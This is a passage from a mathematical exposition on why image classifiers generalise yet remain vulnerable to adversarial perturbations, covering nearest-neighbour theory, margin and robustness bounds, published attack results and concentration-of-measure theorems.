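In an infinite-dimensional space, almost all of the close neighbourhood of a class's members can belong to the other class. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (Györfi, Pestov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, constructed earlier by Preiss and colleagues, that uses an infinite-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a generalisation of the bell curve). One class has positive probability, but its share of any ball shrinks towards zero as the ball gets smaller, even when the ball is centred on a member of that class.

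Györfi and colleagues stress that such failures come from the nearest-neighbour rule and that learning is still possible. Other rules are consistent in every separable metric space. One of them, Proto-NN, first uses unlabelled examples to divide the space into cells, then averages the labels in each cell. Like the fixed cells in the proof above, these cells do not depend on the labelled examples.

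None of these failures can occur if the classes are r-separated. In a separable space, countably many cells with diameters below 2r cover the whole space, and finitely many of them contain nearly all the probability. A growing sample eventually has points in all of those cells, so the error goes to zero. But without a bound on N, this may take arbitrarily long.

### Margins and covering numbers

The cells can also support guarantees for classifiers other than the nearest-neighbour rule. One approach starts from the margin. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, look for a function that is at least +1 on the training examples of one class, X₊, and at most −1 on those of the other, X₋, with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. The value must change by at least 2 between the closest pair of opposite examples, so the constant cannot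 be below 2 divided by their distance. The function

$$g(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,X_+)}{\mathrm{dist}(X_+,X_-)}$$

attains this minimum. It is positive exactly where the nearest example belongs to X₊, so its sign gives the same answers as the nearest-neighbour rule. The oldest and simplest of classifiers is thus a maximum-margin method, like a support vector machine, but without the restriction to flat boundaries. For r-separated classes, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.

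A small Lipschitz constant limits how irregular a function can be, and von Luxburg and Bousquet use this to bound the difference between training and test performance. High dimension is a problem here too. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant on a d-dimensional cube, the main term in the bound shrinks like m^(−1/d), where m is the sample size and d is at least 3. With 784 dimensions, a sample a thousand times larger reduces this term by less than 1 per cent.

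Some of these functions are weighted sums of the distances to chosen points, with a limit on the total weight. If the classifier may use only these sums, the corresponding term falls like 1/√m in any number of dimensions, so a hundred times as many examples cuts it to a tenth. A classifier can therefore generalise because its choice of functions is restricted, even when there are far too few training examples to fill the cells.

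Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, give a bound that applies to any learning algorithm. They call an algorithm robust if we can divide the labelled inputs into K sets, chosen before seeing the sample, so that the classifier does about equally well on a training example and on everything else in the same set. If it does exactly equally well, then with probability at least 1 − q,

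$$|\text{test error}-\text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/q)}{m}}.$$

A margin is enough to satisfy the definition of algorithmic robustness. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier's answer is constant within a distance γ of every training example. The input space can then be divided into cells slightly less than γ across, with each cell counted once per label. With 100 cells, K is 200, and 10,000 training examples limit the difference between training error and expected error to 17 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

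The bound is so much looser than the cell bound partly because it makes no assumption about the true classes, which may overlap. According to *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013), bounds of this type are generally not tight because their covering numbers can be large. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces the dependence on K by using quantities calculated from the training data.

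Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as the sample grows. This weaker form compares the average loss on the training sample with the average loss on typical new samples. It does not require the classifier to treat every point near an example the same way, so the result does not imply that a network with good test accuracy must resist adversarial perturbations.

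### Dropping one premise at a time

Without the sampling premise, more data may not help. Suppose all the specialty beans in the sample come from the excellent harvest and have size and smoothness values of at least 9, while the off beans are borderline cases with values between 3 and 4. A specialty bean at (6, 6) is at least 4.2 units from every specialty example but may be only 2.8 from an off one. The rule then misclassifies it, however many more beans the graders add from the same two sources. The classes are as compact and well separated as before, but some of the cells still contain no sample beans.

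If the covering premise fails, or holds only with an enormous N, the guarantee disappears even when the classes are far apart, as with the two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions. The even and odd strings have the same weakness. Strings from opposite classes can differ by a single digit, so every string needs its own cell. Eight digits require 256 cells and 784 digits require about 10²³⁶, and an example in one cell does not help classify the string in the next.

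Dropping separation does less damage to accuracy. When the two classes of beans meet along the diagonal where size and smoothness add up to 10, we can divide the sheet into squares with sides of 0.1. If a test bean's square holds an example, its nearest neighbour is at most 0.14 away, so the rule can be wrong only if the bean is within 0.14 of the diagonal. This strip contains about 4 per cent of the beans if they are spread evenly. With smaller squares and a larger sample, the strip narrows and the error goes to zero, even though there is no gap between the classes.

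The guarantee of robustness is lost when r is zero, because the corollary then gives no tolerance for any bean. Beans far from the diagonal are still safe from small perturbations, but those right beside it are not. Compactness and a representative sample can therefore be enough for accuracy on average, but a tolerance that holds for every class member also requires separation.

### Average error and the worst nearby point

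Test accuracy is an average over the data distribution. Even a perfect score on 10,000 random test images shows only that errors on new images from the same source are rare. Robust accuracy also depends on nearby points that the source would never produce.

Test accuracy and robust accuracy can differ by as much as 100 percentage points. Cameras record brightness in whole steps, so a classifier that is always right when every pixel has a whole-number value and always wrong otherwise would have a test accuracy of 100 per cent. But changing a single pixel by half a step would make it wrong about any image, so its robust accuracy would be zero for changes of that size. No number of ordinary test images would reveal the problem, because the errors occur only on inputs that have zero probability under the data distribution.

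Adding random noise to the test images would expose this artificial classifier, but random noise cannot generally replace an adversary. If a classifier is wrong in only a billionth of the space around each image, a random change will almost never land there, whereas an adversary can search for those errors and needs to find only one.

In prediction theory, Györfi and colleagues similarly distinguish the error at a fixed point from the error averaged over the distribution. When the quantity to predict has no upper limit, large errors on a set of small probability can still add a lot to the average. A classifier is either right or wrong, so its errors on such a set barely affect its average error. Even convergence at almost every point allows exceptions on a set of probability zero, and an adversary can use them because a perturbed input does not have to come from the distribution.

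Under the three premises, the nearest-neighbour rule's average-case and worst-case accuracy are closely linked. If a test point falls in an occupied cell, the rule correctly classifies both that point and the points around it. Other classifiers may classify the same test points correctly for different reasons, and modern networks must do so on photographs.

In Grover and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, voting among the nearest training images in pixel space classified at most 35.4 per cent of the test images correctly. If the classes are r-separated for some r, however small, the single-neighbour rule makes mistakes only in cells without a training image. At least 64.6 per cent of the test images must then have fallen in such cells, and the bound N/(em) implies roughly 80,000 cells or more. The true number could be vastly larger. The convolutional network in the same comparison classified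 95.1 per cent of the test images correctly.

That accuracy cannot come from having a training image of the right class in nearly every cell of pixel space. The network may generalise because its architecture and training restrict the functions it can learn, or because it computes features in which far fewer cells cover the classes. Neither explanation determines how the network labels images near a photograph in pixel space, so the nearest-neighbour rule's tolerance of r − δ/2 does not carry over to the network.

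## Adversarial perturbations and the contradiction they appear to create

In the early 2010s, a common explanation for the success of deep networks was that their many layers let them generalise far beyond the training images. A network might recognise a chair from a new viewpoint even though the new picture is far from the old ones in pixel distance. This explanation assumed that the network would also handle the easier case of pictures almost identical to a training image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that networks can mislabel such pictures.

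### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues started with an image x that a network f labelled correctly, and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the shortest change r that would make the network give the wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \;\text{ and }\; x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The smallest change that makes a neural network give a chosen wrong label generally cannot be found exactly, so the researchers approximated it. They used a standard optimisation program to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label, which falls as the network moves towards that label. By adjusting the weighting, they found very small changes that made the network give the wrong label.

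The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled all the altered photographs printed in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion for 64 randomly chosen photographs was 0.0065. Distortion here is the L2 length of the change divided by the square root of the number of values, so 0.0065 is typically a change of 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. In a picture with 150,528 values, this is an L2 length of about 2.5, whereas in tests by Gaziv and colleagues, people began to see a different animal only at about 9.

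Random noise similar in size to an adversarial perturbation causes almost no errors. One of the MNIST networks misread only 1.5 per cent of the test digits, but it misread every training digit after adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors on the same digits, and noise with a distortion of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3 per cent of them.

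Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations exploit accidental flaws left by a network's particular training run, and found that networks with no training images in common share some of the same weaknesses. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then altered test digits to fool a network trained on the first half, enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, and showed the results to a network trained on the second half. It misread 43 per cent of them, compared with 2.7 per cent of digits with random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, it misread only 5.9 per cent of the altered digits and 2.4 per cent of the noisy ones.

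Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks violate the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods, the family that includes Braverman's potential functions. They also calculated an upper bound on how much AlexNet could amplify a small change in its input. The bounds on the Lipschitz constants of its eight trained layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is the bound for the whole network. A sufficiently small bound would have ruled out adversarial perturbations, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

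### Three definitions

Later papers define an adversarial perturbation in different ways. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer, c(x) the true class and x′ the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use:

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the answer for the original input.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true class of the original input.
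- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

The coffee bean example shows how these can differ. Suppose again that the true grade changes where size and smoothness add up to 10, but a badly trained classifier has its boundary at 13.

| Original bean | Altered bean | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (6, 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
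| (6, 6) | (5.5, 5.5) | No | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 6) | (7, 7) | Yes | No | No |
| (7, 7) | (4.5, 4.5) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (4.5, 4.5) | (6, 6) | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, the classifier had already misgraded the original bean. In the third, the change corrects its mistake. In the fourth, the bean really has become an off bean, so the new answer is right, though two of the definitions count it as a failure. In the last row, the classifier misses a real change of grade, as in the invariance-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues.

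If the classifier labels the original correctly, then h(x) = c(x), so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If the perturbation keeps the true class, then c(x′) = c(x), so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. When both conditions hold, as in the first row, all three definitions agree. Diochnos and colleagues make the same point in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) about images that look alike to people.

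Researchers can rarely measure the error region because nobody has labelled the altered images. Papers usually report robust accuracy under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the model's answer with the original image's label. According to *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues and much of the later literature use the prediction-change definition.

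Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, avoid the ambiguity by requiring that the classifier label the original correctly and that the perturbation not change the true class. They take the true class to be whatever a person would say, even for pictures that no camera would produce. A photograph of a panda with faint added noise is no longer an ordinary photograph, but people still see a panda, so it belongs to the panda class. Pure noise belongs to no class. This definition matches the distinction between a class region and the examples that occur in the data.

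### How small changes add up

The attack works on linear classifiers as well as deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST, and changes with an average distortion of 0.062 made it misclassify every training digit. For a linear classifier, we can show mathematically why chosen changes are so much more effective than random ones.

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score w·x + b and chooses a class by its sign. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. A change δ shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. This sum is largest when every δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight:

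$$\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

To push the score down instead, the attacker reverses all the signs.

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the products are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and because the tosses are independent, the variance of the sum is ε² times the sum of the squared weights. The typical shift is the square root of this, ε‖w‖₂. The random change and the chosen change have the same size under both L∞ and L2.

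If all d weights are equal in size, the ratio of the two shifts is √d, or about 388 for an image with 150,528 values. For the same image, the ratio is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve and 1 if only one weight is nonzero.

For example, suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and a photograph has a score of 10. The L1 norm of the weights is then about 1,505, so an attacker can bring the score to zero by changing each value by 0.0066, or 1.7 brightness steps. Changes with random signs would typically shift the score by only 3.9, even if every value changed by the full range from black to white.

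A linear classifier is vulnerable to tiny changes when it relies on differences between classes that are themselves tiny in each pixel, so high dimension alone does not make it fragile. For example, a classifier could separate dark pictures, with an average brightness of 0.3, from bright ones, with an average of 0.7, by comparing the average with 0.5. All its weights are equal, so the ratio of 388 applies. But an attacker still has to change every value by 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, however many pixels there are, because the difference between the classes adds up over the coordinates just as the attacker's small effects do.

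Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied the calculation to deep networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They proposed that networks, despite their nonlinear parts, behave too much like linear functions to resist this kind of change. A network has no single list of weights for its input, so they used the gradient of the loss J, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value:

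$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient calculation per image. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

The success of such a crude method is good evidence that small effects add up in networks too, but it does not show that a network is linear between an image and its altered copy. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces along different directions. It found that the original and altered images lay on different pieces, with significantly more creases in the attack direction than in a random one. The strict form of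 the linear explanation is therefore false. A weaker form could still be true, since the score may keep changing in the same direction across many pieces, but the simple formula then no longer predicts how much it changes.

### Large noise and small chosen changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial changes with random noise on the same images. They trained networks to tell two classes apart on three small-image datasets. They moved each correctly classified image in steps along the gradient of the loss until the network's classification changed. They then tested 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, with a maximum L2 length two, five or ten times that of the successful attack. They counted the image as vulnerable to noise if at least one of these perturbations changed the classification.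 They also tested two ready-made ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, ResNet50 and VGG19.

| Test images | Values per image | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise at 2× succeeds | Noise at 5× succeeds | Noise at 10× succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
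| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | Almost none | Almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | Almost none | Almost none | 1.4% |

The attack column gives the share of correctly classified images, and the noise columns give the share of images on which the attack had succeeded. For the small images, the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

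A change of length 1.94 was enough to make one of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassify a picture of a cat. Noise ten times as long, which almost hides the picture from a human viewer, changed the answer in only 83 of 2,000 attempts. For a picture of an aeroplane, a change of length 0.39 was enough, and noise ten times as long changed the answer in 4 of 2,000 attempts.

Sutton and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about a flat decision boundary. If the boundary lies at a distance ε from an image with n values, and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image, then

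$$\text{probability of crossing the boundary}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

As in the linear calculation, a random change in many dimensions moves an image very little in any given direction. For noise ten times as long as the attack, the bound is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for an ImageNet photograph.

The theorem predicts the pattern correctly but not the size of the numbers. If each attempt had a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 attempts would succeed on at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on about 40 per cent. One possible reason is that the gradient does not lead to the nearest part of the boundary. A flat boundary would fit the two examples if it lay at about a third of the measured distance from the cat and half the measured distance from the aeroplane. The boundary may also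 be curved.

Adding noise to the training images did not solve the problem. With the largest noise that Sutton and colleagues tried, the accuracy of the network for cars and birds fell from 96.7 to 89.9 per cent, and the share of its correct answers that an attack could overturn rose from 86 to 98 per cent.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Networks with ordinary training have almost no robust accuracy. The table shows results from three studies, each with its own attack method. The robust accuracies in the ImageNet rows are calculated from the results of Sutton and colleagues and are upper limits, because the attack tried only one direction per image.

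| Classifier | Largest change to any value (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training (Yang and colleagues, 2020) | 0.031 | 93.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 0.031 | About 94% | About 74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, ordinary training | 0.1 | 70.8% | Under 5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19, ordinary training | 0.1 | 66.5% | Under 4% |

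Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust on CIFAR-10, but less accurate on unaltered images. The most accurate classifiers label nearly all of these images correctly, while the robust one scores about six percentage points lower. It also still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that such attacks leave about 10 per cent of images with a label that no longer fits, so some of these failures are excusable. That leaves roughly 16 per cent of images that people would still label correctly but the network does not.

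Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, judge existing defences insufficient. Methods that work against particular attacks usually fail against others. Methods with a mathematical guarantee tend to lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs, need a lot of computation and cover only changes that are small under a norm chosen in advance, which an attacker need not respect.

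### The contradiction as four premises

Szegedy and colleagues remarked that their discovery seemed to contradict the networks' ability to generalise. With the postulates of pattern recognition added, the apparent contradiction has four premises:

1. The classes are compact and separated.
2. The classifier has learned the classes.
3. A small enough change to an image keeps its true class.
4. A change that small alters the classifier's answer for most images.

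To see whether these really conflict, take an image x that the classifier gets right, so that h(x) = c(x). By premise 3, the altered image x′ has the same true class, so c(x′) = c(x). If the classifier is also right about x′, then

$$h(x')=c(x')=c(x)=h(x),$$

and the answer has not changed, which contradicts premise 4. The argument therefore needs the classifier to be right about x′ as well as x. Premise 2 supplies this only if "has learned the classes" means that the decision regions match the class regions at the test images and everywhere within a small distance of them.

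High test accuracy is the usual evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't establish it. Suppose every bean that reaches the graders has a smoothness of exactly 5, and its grade depends only on its size, with specialty beans at 6 or more and off beans at 4 or less. A classifier that adds the size to ten times the smoothness, and labels the bean specialty if the total exceeds 55, grades every one of these beans correctly. But a bean with size 9 and smoothness 5 has a total of 59, so lowering its smoothness by slightly more than 0.4 makes the classifier label it off. Changing the smoothness of any bean by 0.6 in the right direction changes the classifier's answer.

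All four premises hold in this example if "learned" in premise 2 means only being right about every bean that occurs, so the premises are consistent under this weaker reading. The class regions are two simple rectangles, two units apart, and the classifier has a clean accuracy of 100 per cent. No change in smoothness affects the true grade, but the robust accuracy for changes of 0.6 is zero.

Petersen and Zech show in general when this can happen. If a classifier is right wherever data can occur, and every other point is meaningless, adversarial examples cannot exist. If people could still classify some of those other points, such as the panda with faint noise, a classifier can be right about all the data and wrong about those points. If a classifier makes mistakes on the data itself, whether it has adversarial examples depends on how close those mistakes lie to correctly classified points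 of the same class.

The derivation did not use premise 1, which serves to make the strong reading of premise 2 plausible. If the classes are separated and the sample is dense enough, the nearest-neighbour rule is guaranteed to classify points near the data correctly. Anyone who expects the same of a neural network assumes that it generalises for the same reason.

Szegedy and colleagues gave up the strong reading of premise 2. They suggested that the errors form a set of extremely low probability, so a test sample hardly ever contains one, but that the set is dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so there is an error close to virtually every test image. The set can't literally be dense, because a network's scores are continuous. If the correct class has the highest score at some image, it keeps the highest score throughout a small ball around that image, so the ball contains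 no errors. The errors can be near almost every image, as the measurements show, but not arbitrarily near. They also don't have to form tiny pockets. In the bean example, they fill large parts of the plane and have zero probability only because no beans occur there.

Trusov and colleagues reject the same premise but blame the training. They argue that because adversarial perturbations do not mislead people, a correct function from images to labels exists, and neural networks can in principle approximate it. In their view, networks go wrong because training on examples finds a different function. The approximation theorem they cite for class labels is too weak for this argument, since it allows errors on a set of small volume, which could contain the adversarial examples. The argument works if the classes are separated, because the robust classifier that Yang and colleagues constructed has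 continuous scores, which a network can approximate at every point. Even then, a realistic training set may not contain enough information to find the correct function.

Tramèr et al. and Gaziv et al. gave reasons to doubt premise 3, but mainly for changes larger than those in the usual attacks on photographs. Premise 4 still holds in a weaker form for networks with robust training, and the measurements make it hard to deny for networks with ordinary training.

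A different kind of argument challenges Premise 1. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* applies concentration of measure to classifiers. In spaces where the effect is strong, if a classifier gives each of two answers to a substantial share of the inputs, a comparatively small change to nearly any input can alter the classifier's answer. This theorem holds whether or not the answers are right, so we can also apply it to the true labels. If photographs were spread out over such a space, most would lie close to the edge of their class region, and even a perfect classifier would have a decision boundary near almost every image.

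## Whether high dimension forces classes to lie near a decision boundary

The argument from concentration of measure is geometric and does not depend on how a classifier was trained. If it applied to photographs, better training could never remove adversarial perturbations. Whether it applies depends on how much of the space of possible images the classes fill.

### Concentration of measure

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the strip extending 0.1 north from the equator covers 5 per cent of the surface, so the strip and the southern half together cover 55 per cent. In high dimensions, the same strip covers almost all of the northern half.

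| Dimensions | Share of the sphere in one half or within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 500 | 98.7% |
| 3,072 | All but about one part in 70 million |

A typical point on a high-dimensional unit sphere lies near the equator because the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. With n coordinates, each is typically about 1/√n in size, so the point is only about that far from the equator's plane. The same is true of any other given plane through the centre.

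By concentration of measure, if we divide a high-dimensional sphere into two equal parts, nearly every point of one part lies close to the other, even if the parts are jagged or scattered. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, by which a hemisphere grows more slowly than any other set of the same size when we widen each by a given distance.

Images fit more naturally in a cube, with each value between 0 and 1. Suppose the values are independent and evenly distributed, and we split the cube into two classes by whether an image's average brightness exceeds ½. The L2 distance from an image to the dividing surface is √n times the gap between its average and ½. That gap is typically 0.29/√n, so the √n cancels and the typical distance is 0.29 in any dimension. About 95 per cent of images lie within 0.57 of the surface, while two random images with 150,528 values are about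 158 apart.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises proofs that this closeness to a dividing surface holds generally, including in balls and for any division into a few sizeable regions.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving along the inner sphere from random starting points, so every point they reached still belonged to the inner class. The average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

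Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors must be close in this problem if there are any appreciable number of them. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability p. The errors are farthest away on average when they form a single round cap, and even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million limits it to about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer thus little more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and where they could measure the error rate, the distance was always close to this maximum.

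The theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors, and such a classifier exists for this problem. It compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. Moving a point along its sphere never changes the classifier's output, nor does moving it less than 0.15 in any direction.

A simple network can learn this solution. Gilmer and colleagues also trained one that, after a rotation of the input, computes

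$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It is right everywhere on both spheres only if every αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. Trained on 50 million points, the network met this condition. Trained on one million, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so its score depends on the average coefficient. An adversary can instead move the point towards the direction with the worst one.

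*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a different method, using features designed to change little under small perturbations, can give a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest sample. High dimension makes it easy for a classifier to be accurate on average and still wrong in many particular directions, but it does not force those errors.

### A theorem for the unit cube

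Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a result in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that covers perfect classifiers too. Let U be the peak density of class i in the unit cube, where a class that fills the cube evenly has U = 1. Suppose the classifier's decision region for class i takes up at most half of the cube's volume. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

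$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Shafahi and colleagues write −2πε² in the exponent, but their lemma gives −πε². The volume condition is mild because at most one class can have a decision region larger than half the cube.

The proof of the theorem starts with the part of the cube outside the decision region. This part fills at least half the cube, so by concentration of measure all but a fraction e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of it. Correctly classified points that no change of length ε can move out of the region must lie in the remainder. The probability that a point from the class lies there is at most U times the remainder's volume.

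With ε = 1 and U = 1, the bound is 99.3 per cent. A change of that length moves each value in a CIFAR-10 image by an average of under five brightness steps out of 255, and in an image with 150,528 values, the average is less than one step. With U = 1,000, the bound is negative at ε = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, but at ε = 2 the bound is 99.97 per cent. A fixed peak density, however large, is therefore not enough to avoid the problem as the dimension grows. U must grow exponentially with the dimension.

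If the classifier is perfect, the altered image truly belongs to another class. Shafahi and colleagues count this as an adversarial example, but a perturbation is adversarial in the strict sense only if it keeps the true class. Here the theorem shows that the classes themselves are not r-separated by any useful distance.

The choice of norm also matters. Suppose the class depends only on whether the first value in the image exceeds ½. An L2 change of ½ can alter the class of any image. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the first value move by only 0.031, which is enough to alter the class of about 6 per cent of images if they are spread evenly over the unit cube. Shafahi and colleagues find that their bound gives little information about small L∞ changes in general, and that examples like this come close to the bound.

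### Why small volume disarms the theorem

If all of a class's probability lies in a set of volume V, its average density there is 1/V, so U is at least 1/V. Compactness in the sense of small volume can therefore make the bound vacuous.

If the dark pictures in the earlier example have an average brightness of at most 0.3 and the bright ones at least 0.7, then for images the size of CIFAR-10's, each class takes up less than 10⁻³²⁰ of the cube, so U is more than 10³²⁰. With U this large, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at ordinary perturbation sizes. The classes are at least 22 units apart in L2 distance, and a classifier that compares the average brightness with ½ withstands any L2 change smaller than 11. Classes spread evenly through a cube with the same number of dimensions would be very fragile.

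Real images may lie on surfaces with no volume, which would make U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the theorem could still matter if we thicken such a surface by adding a little random noise to every pixel, then look for adversarial examples of the noisy images. But the thickened surface still has a tiny volume. If the noise moves each value by up to 0.01 either way, a surface of low intrinsic dimension becomes only about 0.02 thick in almost every direction. The peak density then grows so quickly with dimension that the bound is useless for any change that fits inside the cube.

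Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that may answer "don't know". Its regions for the named classes could be small and far apart. An adversary could still push an image out of its class's region, but the classifier would then answer "don't know" instead of giving a wrong label.

### Localisation and separation as conditions for robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed that some localisation is necessary. They scale the data to lie in a ball of radius 1, a short distance inside its edge. Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most δ when an adversary can make any L2 change of up to ε. Then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set of volume at most

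$$C\,e^{-\varepsilon n},$$

where C is the volume of the classifier's decision region for that class. This is a localised distribution. Pal and colleagues call it "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

For the proof, let A be the decision region and A⁻ the part of it at least ε from the edge. Every member that the classifier handles robustly lies in A⁻. Now place a ball of radius ε around each point of A⁻. All these balls stay inside A, so the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which compares the volumes of sets before and after such an expansion, gives

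$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge \mathrm{Vol}(A^-)^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

where B is the whole unit ball. Since A lies inside B, we can replace Vol(B) with the smaller Vol(A) and rearrange:

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^-)\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\le e^{-\varepsilon n}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

If an orange's peel is a tenth of its radius thick, peeling it leaves 73 per cent of its volume, but a 500-dimensional orange with the same proportions would keep only about 10⁻²³ of its volume. The peel corresponds to the region near a decision boundary. For a classifier to be robust, the members of each class must lie inside the peel, so they must fit into a tiny fraction of the volume.

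The theorem is weak when one class is much more common than the others. If 95 per cent of the pictures show dogs and 5 per cent show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, under any attack. It assigns the entire space to dogs, so the dogs don't have to be localised in any meaningful sense. When the classes are equally common, a similar bound applies to every class, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

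Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set, and no classifier could tell even their unaltered members apart. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of any other class's set. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It assigns everything within ε of a class's set to that class, except where these enlarged sets overlap.

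These theorems restate the classical compactness and separation postulates as conditions for robustness, with "compact" now meaning small in volume. But the proof that a robust classifier exists uses only how much probability the sets hold and how far apart they are, not their volume. The result for r-separated classes by Yang and colleagues is the case where δ and γ are both zero. Separation is therefore the condition that guarantees a robust classifier, and for equally common classes it also implies localisation. Finding that image classes are localised rules out one reason a robust classifier might not exist, but does not establish that one exists.

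Pal and colleagues think natural photographs probably satisfy both conditions, because a small change to a picture of a dog seldom makes it look like a cat. The sets of dog and cat pictures could still be so complicated that a learning algorithm only roughly approximates them, well enough to classify ordinary pictures but not adversarially perturbed ones.

### Measuring concentration in image collections

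Researchers have also tried to measure concentration of measure in real images. For a given error rate, they look for the arrangement of errors that leaves the fewest images within a small perturbation of an error. If most images are still that close to one, no classifier with that error rate can be robust.

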